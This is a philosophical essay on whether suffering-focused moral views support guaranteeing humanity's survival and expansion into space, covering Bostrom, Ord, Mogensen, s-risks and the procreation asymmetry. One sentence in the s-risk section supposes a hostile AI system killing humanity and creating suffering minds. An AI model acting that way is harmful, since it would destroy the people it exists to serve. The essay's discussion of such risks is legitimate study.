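# Suffering-focused ethics and guarantees of human survival and expansion into space

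## What would be guaranteed, and what makes a moral view suffering-focused?

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. Some people who hold these views object to the common hope that humanity will survive indefinitely and eventually spread beyond Earth. The disagreement sharpens when someone proposes to make that hope binding. Suppose governments are drafting a charter for the world after advanced AI, and one clause reads, "No one shall ever let humanity die out, and humanity may settle other stars." Most people would probably sign it readily. Someone who gives special weight to suffering might refuse, because a civilisation spread over many star systems could contain vastly more sentient beings, and vastly more suffering, than Earth ever has.

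The clause is invented, though it has a mild precedent. UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997) contains an article headed "Maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", under which present generations "should strive" for that end, a duty nobody can enforce. UNESCO also asks in the declaration that future generations keep full freedom to choose their own political, economic and social systems. A permanent clause would take away some of that freedom.

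### Four promises in one clause

The clause combines different promises, and it is possible to keep one while breaking another. A promise not to kill anyone now alive protects individuals, but humanity could go extinct without anyone breaking it if everyone lived to a great age and nobody had children. A survival guarantee is a permanent commitment not to let humanity go extinct. It protects the species but no particular person, so it would still be met if a war killed everyone except a few thousand people in a shelter.

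An expansion guarantee is a permanent commitment that humanity or its successors may settle space. Those successors might be digital minds or AI systems rather than biological humans. The guarantee forbids anyone from preventing settlement but does not require anyone to settle, so it could hold forever even if nobody left Earth. Promoting expansion goes further because it requires someone to spend resources on making settlement happen, perhaps as early and as widely as possible.

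Read literally, the imagined clause guarantees human survival and permits expansion into space but does not require it. Most signatories would take a ban on killing for granted. A person can accept some of these promises and reject others. For example, someone who would never harm a living person may still decline to promise that there will always be people.

### The case for the guarantees

The best-known argument in favour is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and Bostrom estimates how many lives that energy could have supported. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these assumptions,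 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds could run at once. If each life lasts roughly a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and more than 10¹³ potential lives would still be lost with each second of delay. He puts little weight on the exact numbers, since his argument requires only that they be huge.

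Bostrom concludes that humanity should put care before speed in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will probably move the date of settlement by only years or decades, so whether settlement happens matters far more than when. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years (one per cent of a billion years is ten million). For a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness minus total suffering, weighted equally, reducing existential risk is therefore "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, expresses the same priority: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe.

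Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. If humanity survived for a billion years but was banned from leaving Earth, that would presumably count as an existential catastrophe. So his reasoning supports the charter's guarantees of both survival and expansion, and it seems to support promoting expansion as well as permitting it.

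Bostrom points out that the conclusion also holds for non-utilitarians who value flourishing, meaningful relationships or noble character, provided that they add value up across persons and do not discount future value, though even these conditions can be loosened somewhat. He also considers utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction is bad because it would cut perhaps forty years from each of about six billion lives, which is terrible but comparable with poverty or disease. The stakes are higher if some people alive today might live long enough to share in the settlement of space, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below 1 per cent. Such a utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety, because people alive today would not benefit from a safe future that arrives after they have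 died.

The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, an assumption Bostrom states openly and calls weak. He observes that people commonly suppose present lives are worth living, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could likely secure at least minimally favourable conditions. Suffering-focused critics can question this assumption, or they can grant it for nearly every future life and ask whether the good lives make up for the rest.

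Another argument for settlement does not depend on these numbers. While all humans live on one planet, one disaster can kill them all, and a self-sustaining colony elsewhere would leave survivors. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends this idea in *We the Living* (2026), a combative essay against people he calls space sceptics. When critics ask whom such a refuge would be for, he answers that nobody asks this about a lifeboat in a shipwreck, because people first want to know whether it works. He also quotes a more careful objection from James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues, who argue that the direct beneficiaries of a settlement are the settlers and their descendants, and that a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation on Earth would still kill everyone who had stayed.

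Ćirković replies with the example of smallpox. The disease had left the United States decades before it was eradicated elsewhere, yet nobody would have told a Chicago resident that vaccination in West Bengal did not benefit humanity. The comparison shows that a project can deserve everyone's support while directly helping only some people. It doesn't answer the narrower point, made by Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues, that settlement insures the species but offers little protection to the particular people who remain on Earth.

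### Why advanced AI makes a permanent promise thinkable

Earlier generations could write a permanent rule into a constitution, but they could not make their descendants keep it. Later parliaments amend constitutions, states collapse, and the people who pledged to uphold the rule die. AI systems that kept fixed goals and outlasted their makers might enforce a rule for a very long time. The same technology might also make it practical to settle other stars, so people could gain the power to expand into space and the power to bind later generations at about the same time. This is conjecture about systems that do not yet exist, but if people wait for proof before writing a charter, it might come too late to shape those systems.

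*Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, contains an example close to the charter clause. The world's governments can merge into one strong government, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but also lock in authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Anyone who cared only about existential risk would have to support the merger. But if the undamaged future is worth 100, refusing the merger yields 99 in expectation and accepting it yields 95. MacAskill and Assadi think that the values people build into transformative AI, and the design of the first global institutions, could have permanent effects of this kind. They are not particular supporters of suffering-focused ethics, and their example assumes that the future is good on balance, but even on that assumption, guaranteeing survival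 in this way does more harm than good.

### How much happiness can outweigh

Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, treat how suffering-focused a moral view is as a matter of degree. They describe the core of these views as a foremost priority on reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than everyday discomfort. By suffering, they mainly mean something that a being feels. Most suffering-focused views leave room for other values, according to *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering in the long-term future.

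Suffering-focused views differ most plainly on how much happiness, if any, can make up for suffering. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished four positions. The table compares them with classical utilitarianism, using H for the total happiness in a possible future and S for the total suffering.

| View | How someone who holds it ranks two futures |
|---|---|
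| Classical utilitarianism | By H − S |
| Negative-leaning view | By H − kS, where k is greater than 1 |
| Lexical threshold view | Less suffering beyond the threshold comes first; H can outweigh milder suffering |
| Lexical view | Less S comes first; H only breaks ties |
| Absolute negative utilitarianism | By S alone; less is better |

Ord imagines someone who pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and who enjoys the scent more than the prick hurts. On a negative-leaning view, the scent may still outweigh the prick if it is pleasant enough to overcome the extra weight on pain. It can also outweigh the prick on a lexical threshold view, because a pinprick is far below any threshold that people actually propose. On a lexical view, no scent, or even a lifetime of them, could outweigh the prick, but the afternoon with the rose is still better than an equally painful afternoon without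 it. An absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent between those two afternoons.

The threshold idea draws on cases much worse than thorns. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a choice between dying painlessly now and undergoing a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Some people would accept the torture and others would not. Refusing suggests that, for that person, even decades of bliss do not make up for such suffering. Accepting settles less than it may seem to, because someone who would accept the torture for herself might still hesitate to impose it on one being so that another could have the bliss.

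The implications of negative-leaning views depend almost entirely on k. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) calls this quantity the normative exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Ord doubts that the rate means much without an explanation of how to measure happiness and suffering on one scale. He also allows for versions in which the trade-off is not a constant multiple, so the formula in the table is the simplest case.

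Ord, who supplies these labels, is an opponent of negative utilitarianism. Simon Knutsson (2016) called his essay an inadequate place to learn about the view, partly because Ord makes strong claims without directing readers to publications that challenge them. Ord's definitions are still usable, but authors use the word "weak" differently. Ord uses it only for negative-leaning views, whereas Knutsson and Vinding apply it to any consequentialist view that gives happiness some moral role but generally puts suffering first, including views on which some misery cannot be compensated for.

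Ord also describes people who only look suffering-focused. A classical utilitarian may weigh happiness and suffering equally but believe that most human lives contain more suffering than happiness. That person might vote against the charter clause alongside a negative utilitarian, but would change sides if they learned that lives were better than they had seemed.

Some people who hold the absolute view accept that happiness is real and good to have, and deny only that anyone has a duty to create more of it. Others doubt that happiness is a positive counterpart to suffering. Knutsson and Vinding share this doubt, although they say that the priority they give to suffering does not depend on it. They think a life can be flawed or, at best, flawless. Bostrom sees suns heating empty rooms and a vast endowment going to waste, whereas Knutsson and Vinding find empty space "unproblematic, flawless,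 and peaceful".

Not all suffering-focused consequentialists add up suffering. Richard Ryder, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, gives priority to whoever suffers most and denies that the number of sufferers measures moral significance. He would presumably worry about a huge population mainly because it makes an extraordinarily bad life more likely.

### The procreation asymmetry

Many people who would reject all four of those positions still resist the idea that humanity ought to fill the galaxy with happy people. They usually have in mind the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is a moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create a person merely because that person's life would be happy. In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017), Earl defines a happy person as someone whose life is worth living and a miserable person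 as someone whose life is not, and credits Jan Narveson with first stating the pair of claims in 1967. Narveson's later slogan is better known: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the intuition with a choice between two planets. One is empty, and a traveller could bring a million happy beings into existence there. On the other, a thousand beings live in misery, and the traveller could give them the means to live happily. The traveller has time to visit only one. Many people would help the thousand, although the other trip would produce a thousand times as many happy lives.

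Accepting the asymmetry differs from giving suffering more weight than happiness. Someone who accepts it can treat joy and pain within an existing life as equally important, and disagree with classical utilitarians only about creating new lives. Knutsson and Vinding accordingly say that the view that extra beings do not make things better tends towards a suffering focus but does not entail one.

Melinda Roberts (2025) takes a similar position in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. She holds that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best one can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds this view has no objection to survival as such, but also no reason to guarantee it for its own sake.

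Philosophers have found the asymmetry easier to believe than to justify. Frick (2014) defends it in his dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, judge his account more plausible than its predecessors but still find fault with it. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* argues for the opposite view, that making happy people is good.

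### Duties, rights and politics

Several suffering-focused thinkers rank whole futures by their consequences only partly or not at all. Knutsson and Vinding give the example of Ragnar Ohlsson, who proposed a Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs in 1979. The principle holds that it is wrong to kill someone, cause them unbearable suffering or degradation, or fail to save them from such a fate, and that benefits to people whose lives would be acceptable anyway cannot outweigh that wrong. Applied to the charter, it would rule out the argument that the settlers' bliss makes up for the torment of others. It would also rule out killing people to benefit those who are already well enough off.

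Jamie Mayerfeld, another of their examples, defends a duty to relieve suffering, which other moral considerations can override, alongside human rights that protect life and autonomy. He too believes that no number of blissful lives could justify allowing one person's lifelong torture. Other writers start from character and ask what a compassionate person would do. Knutsson and Vinding also mention Buddhist ethics, in particular the Mahayana tradition and its eighth-century philosopher Shantideva, who urged his readers to dispel the pain of all beings.

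Karl Popper's version is the most directly relevant to a charter because it concerns public policy. He regarded human misery as the most urgent problem for a rational policy. He held that happiness was not such a problem, and that caring for other people's happiness was something for a close circle of friends. Someone who agrees with Popper could accept that private citizens may pursue whatever joys they like and still object to a government that guaranteed expansion before it had dealt with misery.

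### S-risk

A guarantee of survival would not guarantee that the survivors live well. Suffering-focused writers call the worst possibilities s-risks, short for suffering risks, meaning risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. Althaus and Gloor's Center on Long-Term Risk paper on astronomical suffering uses a slightly different definition, under which the suffering must be significant relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could influence. On either definition, the scale is far larger than that of any war or famine in history.

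Extinction risk concerns whether anyone will exist in the future, while s-risk concerns how much those who exist will suffer. An asteroid that killed all life on Earth would cause extinction, but it would not create an s-risk unless it somehow affected sentient life elsewhere. A hostile AI system could cause both if it killed humanity and then created suffering minds for its own purposes. The Alignment Forum's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* counts s-risks as a kind of existential risk on Bostrom's original definition, because they threaten to curtail the potential of intelligent life. Althaus and Gloor think s-risks do not always meet that definition, and give a numerical example.

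Suppose that the future already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and that some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The happy individuals outnumber the unhappy ones ten billion to one. A classical utilitarian would consider this future extremely good, and it involves no existential catastrophe, except in the weak sense that it would have been even better if the added individuals had been happy too. Yet 10²⁵ is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive, so the event is an s-risk by any standard. Humanity has still survived and settled the stars, so nobody has broken the charter clause.

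## How do suffering-focused views rank extinction, survival on Earth and expansion into space?

People can agree on how much happiness and suffering a future would contain and still disagree about whether it should happen. An example with three possible futures and invented numbers shows where suffering-focused views differ from classical utilitarianism and from one another. In the first future, humanity dies out painlessly, leaving no happiness and no suffering. In the second, it survives on Earth, with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. In the third, it expands into space, with 1,000,000 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering. The example leaves out animals, aliens and any moral difference between ways of dying out.

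### Scoring the three futures

Each future's score in the table is its happiness minus k times its suffering, where k is the weight that someone with a negative-leaning view puts on suffering.

| k | Extinction | Survival on Earth | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (classical utilitarianism) | 0 | 990 | 990,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 99 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | −10 | −10,000 |
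| 200 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |

Each inhabited future contains 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so both scores reach zero at k = 100. Expansion contains a thousand times as much of each as the Earth future, so its score is a thousand times the Earth future's for any k. Expansion is therefore the best of the three futures when k is below 100 and the scores are positive, and the worst when k is above 100 and they are negative. Two people who set k at 99 and 101 would rank the three futures in opposite orders, even though they would agree about almost every everyday choice.

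Survival on Earth never ranks first under this formula, because its score always lies between the other two. The ranking can change if expansion alters the ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose settlement brought 100,000 units of suffering instead of 10,000. At k = 50, Earth would still score 500 but expansion would score −4,000,000, so survival on Earth would rank first. If settlement brought only 1,000 units, then at k = 200 expansion would score 800,000 and Earth −1,000, so someone could think life on Earth is bad on balance and still want humanity to expand into space. Whether real settlement would improve or worsen the ratio is an empirical question.

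With the original numbers, the absolute and lexical views both rank extinction first, survival on Earth second and expansion last. The totals for suffering are 0, 10 and 10,000. Happiness matters on the lexical view only when suffering is equal, and never on the absolute view, so multiplying the settlers' happiness by a trillion would change nothing. The two views would differ only if settlers could fill the galaxy without any suffering. The lexical view would then rank expansion above extinction, while the absolute view would rank them equally. Any suffering among the settlers, even one headache, would put extinction first again on both views.

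A lexical threshold view allows a different order. Suppose that all the suffering on Earth is mild, such as aches and disappointments, and that one of expansion's 10,000 units of suffering is agony beyond the threshold. Expansion then ranks last because only it contains such agony. Extinction and survival on Earth contain none, so they can be compared by their happiness and mild suffering. Earth's 1,000 units of happiness outweigh its 10 units of mild suffering unless the view also gives mild suffering a very heavy weight. The ranking is therefore survival on Earth, then extinction, then expansion. Someone who held this view could sign a survival guarantee and refuse an expansion guarantee.

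The result rests on the optimistic assumption that suffering on Earth stays below the threshold, even though people die of burns and under torture. If such suffering exceeds the threshold and will continue, survival on Earth ranks below extinction. If the threshold is so high that no settler in space ever reaches it, suffering can be weighed against happiness as usual, and expansion may rank first.

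### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Lukas Gloor, co-author of the Center on Long-Term Risk paper on astronomical suffering, divides moral views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly give people reason to make bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused views mainly give them reason to bring about very good ones, such as a vast and lasting utopia. Which group a view belongs to depends on expectations about the future as well as values. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks there is more future happiness to create than suffering to prevent. A classical utilitarian who expected a dreadful future, with little chance of making it a happy one, would count as downside-focused.

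Gloor compares several futures, including the world continuing as it is, a paradise confined to Earth, a paradise across many galaxies, and a settled universe full of misery. Reaching the galactic paradise matters most to upside-focused people, while avoiding the miserable universe matters most to downside-focused people. Gloor points out that if the world continuing as it is and the miserable universe each had a 10 per cent chance, turning every case of the first into paradise would prevent far less suffering than cutting the chance of the second by one percentage point.

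He also considers a flawed galactic paradise in which 1 per cent of lives are constant misery. Upside-focused people would rank it close to perfection, but someone with a strongly downside-focused view would rank it well below the present world. Such a person might even prefer the paradise that stays on Earth to the flawless galactic one, because the attempt to expand could go wrong.

Gloor tentatively suggests that negative-leaning views become downside-focused when their holders treat preventing extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He also gives a more cautious figure of 1,000. The invented example flips at 100 too, but only by coincidence, because its flip point follows from the made-up ratio of happiness to suffering. Gloor's cut-off rests on his judgement of how the future may go, and he warns that such forecasts deserve a lot of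 caution and that people can reasonably disagree with his.

The comparison is also hard because presumably nobody has experienced the most intense happiness or suffering possible. Many people feel that the worst suffering they can imagine is much more intense than the greatest happiness. Gloor notes that evolution might explain this. An animal that could make itself blissful at will would neglect to eat or flee, whereas there was less selection pressure against animals being able to torture themselves. If this explanation is right, technology might one day produce happiness as intense as any suffering. But the difference might instead come from the nature of happiness and suffering, and then no technology would remove it.

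### What one unit of suffering means

A rate of 100 to 1 depends on the choice of units. If the people in the example had measured suffering in units a tenth of the size, Earth would contain 100 units of suffering, expansion would contain 100,000, and the ranking would flip at k = 10, even though neither future would have changed.

Ord thinks this problem makes negative-leaning views incoherent unless their holders accept an unwelcome consequence. He can find only two ways to put happiness and suffering on one scale. One is to measure how morally good or bad each is, but then a unit of happiness matters exactly as much as a unit of suffering by definition, so suffering cannot have extra weight. The other is to measure how much each affects a person's wellbeing, but then anyone who gives suffering extra weight must sometimes condemn a trade that leaves a person better off.

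The Center for Reducing Suffering, which defends suffering-focused views, replies in its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* that Ord overlooks felt intensity. If a pain and a pleasure can be equally intense, it is coherent to think that the pain is worse than the pleasure is good. Classical utilitarians face the same difficulty, because they also need a common scale before they can give the two equal weight.

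In a short online video, Benthamite suggests using matter to define units of happiness and suffering. One unit of happiness is the state of the happiest brain that could be built from a certain number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the state of the brain that would suffer most, built from the same number. This definition suits the question of expansion because a civilisation that settles space has to decide what to do with the matter it finds.

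These replies seem to answer the charge of incoherence, but they don't establish how large k should be. The Center for Reducing Suffering itself questions whether pains and pleasures share a scale of intensity. A negative-leaning view is therefore hard to apply, even if it is coherent, because its ranking of expansion can depend on k, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Can anything make up for a tortured life?

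Lexical threshold views need no exchange rate for the worst suffering, but the threshold can look like an arbitrary addition. In *The weight of suffering* (2022, later published in the *Journal of Philosophy*), Mogensen derives a version of the view from premises that many people outside suffering-focused ethics would find plausible. He wants to know what people have to give up if they reject the conclusion, and does not claim that anyone should accept it.

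The conclusion concerns whole lives. There is some level of lifetime suffering so bad that adding even one life at that level makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. If Earth's population stays the same, adding a galaxy of blissful settlers and one tortured settler is worse than adding no one. Mogensen uses five premises:

1. Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness).
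2. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity).
3. Adding the same unaffected people to two populations does not change which is better (separability).
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
5. Adding good lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even when those lives are only slightly bad.

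The fourth premise is incompatible with the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. In the version Mogensen takes from the philosopher Mulgan, this is the claim that some vast population of people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. Many philosophers find this claim very hard to believe.

In this proof, T stands for a tortured life, L for a slightly bad one, and ≥ for "at least as good as". The first step is to show that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it were not, then by completeness T ≥ nL for some number n. Adding T to both sides gives 2T ≥ nL + T, and adding nL to both sides of the original gives T + nL ≥ 2nL. Together these yield 2T ≥ 2nL. Repeating the move shows that, for any number m, m tortured lives are at least as good as m times n slightly bad ones, which contradicts the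 fourth premise.

By the fifth premise, however many good lives are added to any population, also adding some number of slightly bad lives would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so replacing them with it makes the result even worse. Adding the good lives and one tortured life is therefore also a change for the worse.

### Ways to resist the argument

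Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. Giving up separability would mean that whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He thinks it plausible to give up completeness and allow that some populations are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. But this only weakens the conclusion to the claim that some number of tortured lives, rather than a single one, can never be made up for.

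That number might be ten billion, as in Mulgan's example. Ten billion is small compared with the 10²⁸ expected future people in an estimate that Mogensen cites. If each of those people had a one in 10¹⁸ chance of a tortured life, the expected number of such lives would reach ten billion.

A total utilitarian can reject the fourth premise by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which Mogensen notes that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson claim not to see as repugnant. One could instead deny that large numbers of tortured lives can be ranked against still larger numbers of slightly bad ones. But if the other premises besides completeness hold, extinction would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however blissful everyone else was.

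Mogensen is more interested in rejecting the fifth premise. On a theory called lexical total utilitarianism, each life has two scores. The first records how the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second covers more trivial goods and bads. Each score is added up across everyone and, on the theory's simplest version, the second total is used only to break ties in the first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a deeply good life scores (1, 0) and a life just short of worth living scores (0, −1). One deeply good life and a million lives just short of worth living total (1, −1,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Six deeply good lives could outweigh even a tortured life that scored (−5, 0).

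Rejecting the fifth premise also affects how to judge the world as it is. Mogensen cites figures of about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. A tuna or cod may produce a million young, most of which die almost at once, so a vast number of animal lives may fall slightly short of being worth living. If the fifth premise is true, these lives could together outweigh everything good in human lives. Someone who rejects it can hold that the best human lives still make the world good overall.

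Even people who accept Mogensen's conclusion may rank the three futures differently, because they can put the threshold in different places. He allows that it might be so low that nobody can be sure anyone will ever live a life that bad. He also doubts that ordinary intuitions establish a threshold. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and a few citizens walk away. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child is in a far-off country and her suffering doesn't produce the city's joy, even though rescuing her would still end that joy.

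The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* gives two answers. First, the child's suffering is horrific but far from the worst possible, so the threshold could lie well beyond it. Second, asking whether to destroy a happy city brings in the badness of destruction, so it would be fairer to ask whether to create the city and the child in the first place. That question is also closer to the choice about expansion, since the settlers do not yet exist.

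Mogensen sets aside uncertainty, which any real decision would involve. Michael Huemer has argued that lexical theories lead to absurdity when outcomes are uncertain. If any chance of a tortured life takes priority over any amount of happiness, a one in a trillion chance would be enough to forbid a settlement, and perhaps a birth. If small chances don't count, someone has to set a cutoff, and many chances below it can add up to near certainty. Philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this problem, but anyone who applies a lexical threshold view when voting on a charter would need to choose one.

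### Happiness that nobody misses

Apart from the charge that negative utilitarians ought to want the world destroyed, Ord objects that both the absolute and lexical versions of the view are devastatingly callous. He imagines a utopia with no suffering whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly all their joy, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures. An absolute negative utilitarian is indifferent to whether this happens. Someone with a lexical view would want to prevent it, but would accept it for everyone if it spared one person the prick of a rose thorn.

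The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that words such as "lose" suggest distress, although by stipulation nobody in the drab world feels bored or deprived. If nobody existed yet, and the choice were between creating blissful people and creating perfectly untroubled people, it would be less clear that choosing the untroubled people was wrong. The pinprick, by contrast, hurts someone when it happens.

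This reply works well when the question is whether to create settlers, because people who never exist lose nothing. It works less well for absolute negative utilitarians than for people with a lexical view. If neither of two possible worlds contained any suffering, many people would still think it better to create the joyful one, but an absolute negative utilitarian could not agree.

In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that many familiar counterexamples to the view have equally bad counterparts for classical utilitarians, but claims to have found one that does not. He uses "negative utilitarianism" to mean the aim of minimising total pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* quotes the case, which compares two outcomes in which the same people live equally long. In one, everyone enjoys a century of pure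 bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else has a century with no pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so someone who minimises total pain must choose the torture. Yet the blissful outcome is more equal, contains less torture, and seems better for every person.

The case counts against the absolute view and the version of the lexical view that adds up all suffering. A lexical threshold view avoids this objection if torture lies beyond its threshold but pinpricks do not. Any negative-leaning view with a moderate k also avoids it, because a century of bliss vastly outweighs one pinprick. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that the case gets much of its force from adding up tiny pains, which classical utilitarians do too. If everyone instead had a neutral century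 and then a pinprick, classical utilitarians would also choose the torture.

It then offers counterparts, the first of which is a choice between two outcomes. In one, everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the other, one person is in torment for a century, while everyone else has equal amounts of tiny pains and tiny pleasures, followed by two more tiny pleasures. With enough people, a classical utilitarian must choose the second outcome. Gustafsson replies that if the pleasures really match the pains in intensity, most people are better off in that outcome. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks this assumes the point at issue and ignores the victim. In its harsher version, everyone else endures fifty years of torture but also has fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one extra tiny pleasure. A classical utilitarian must again prefer this to a neutral century for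 all if the population is large enough. In an informal survey of 99 people, roughly 45 per cent said they would not endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. This is weak evidence that the classical utilitarian's choice would be unpopular.

These counterparts are hard to accept, but Gustafsson seems right that his case is different. Classical utilitarians add up individual wellbeing, so they never choose an outcome that is worse for everyone by their own measure. In Gustafsson's case, a person who minimises pain does choose such an outcome, unless bliss adds nothing to how well a life goes. Epicureans and many Buddhists think that a life free of pain lacks nothing. For someone who agrees with them, the case is no objection to minimising pain, but most people would have to change their idea of a good life to agree.

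### How sharp is the threshold?

Lexical threshold views have their own difficulty with small differences. Ord imagines a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each is only finitely many times as bad as the next, then agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. For instance, if there were a hundred steps and each pain were ten times as bad as the next, the agony would be 10¹⁰⁰ times as bad as the pinprick. Since some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness could then outweigh the agony of a million people. Ord argues that to avoid this, one must accept a strange jump somewhere, for example that one of two almost indistinguishable pains is infinitely worse than the other.

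Knutsson, whom the Center for Reducing Suffering quotes, says that "infinitely worse" adds a claim that someone with a threshold view doesn't need to make. They need only say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things. The Center adds that Ord assumes amounts of value add up like ordinary numbers, which holders of lexical views deny. It also sees no need for a sharp threshold.

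Giving up ordinary numbers does not by itself remove the jump. Suppose that for each pain in the series, some number of the next mildest pains would be at least as bad. Multiplying down the series, as in Mogensen's proof, would then give a number of pinpricks at least as bad as the agony. So if no number of pinpricks is that bad, the series must contain two neighbouring pains where no number of the milder one is at least as bad as a single instance of the worse one. Someone who dislikes a sharp line can reply that these pains cannot be ranked against each other, or that there is no fact about exactly where the break falls. Both replies are defensible, but under either one the view may not definitely rank two futures whose worst suffering lies near the break.

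Gustafsson illustrates the same weakness with another choice. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person suffers the shortest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. A strict threshold view favours the second outcome, however many people there are.

One answer from the Center for Reducing Suffering is to put the threshold where mild discomfort ends and genuine pain begins. The second outcome is then only a century of mild discomfort, which is easier to accept. But with a threshold that low, survival on Earth would rank below extinction, much as it does on the lexical view, because anyone who lives on Earth for long will feel genuine pain. A person who wants to keep survival on Earth ranked first needs a higher threshold, and then has to prefer a century of nearly severe pain for everyone to an instant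 of slightly worse pain for one person. The other answer is to deny that the threshold is sharp, which avoids Gustafsson's case but leaves some futures without a ranking.

### Trades that people accept for themselves

The argument Ord considers strongest applies to every form of negative utilitarianism. People accept some suffering for happiness when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time or work hard to buy nicer food, and such trades can improve their lives. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, both measured by what they contribute to wellbeing. If suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness, the trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, so it is morally bad even though everyone gains from it. The same is true for any weight above 2.

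The Center for Reducing Suffering doubts that the everyday examples show this, because exercise prevents later ill health and people who hurry to the theatre may be avoiding embarrassment or regret. It also denies that widespread behaviour proves much, since many people smoke. More importantly, someone with a negative-leaning view can put the extra weight inside wellbeing itself. Suffering would then harm a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them, and a trade that scored −40 would leave that person worse off. A negative-leaning view also doesn't imply that anyone should interfere with other people's trades, because such paternalism would probably do more harm than good.

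Putting the weight inside wellbeing removes the conflict between morality and people's interests. But if k is 100, people who know both experiences well and willingly trade one for the other at a much lower rate must be badly mistaken about their own good. That is more believable for agony than for hunger during the last scene of a film. A view that reserves its heaviest weights for extreme suffering would fit such cases better than one with a fixed k.

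Ord also argues that if most lives contain more bad than good, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saves the fewest lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that a life can prevent more suffering in others than it contains, and that some negative utilitarians think it is bad in itself to thwart someone's wish to go on living. Classical utilitarians face a similar implication for people whose remaining lives would be miserable, and they too say that killing usually has terrible effects on others.

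Ord suspects that many people are drawn to negative utilitarianism by intuitions that other theories explain better. He proposes a test in which you can either spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If you would rather help the wretched person, your concern may be for whoever is worst off rather than for suffering in particular. That concern would not necessarily favour expansion. Gloor expects that most theories that prioritise the worst off will turn out to be downside-focused, since the worst off in a vast civilisation could be people whose lives are not worth living.

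## How could expansion into space multiply suffering?

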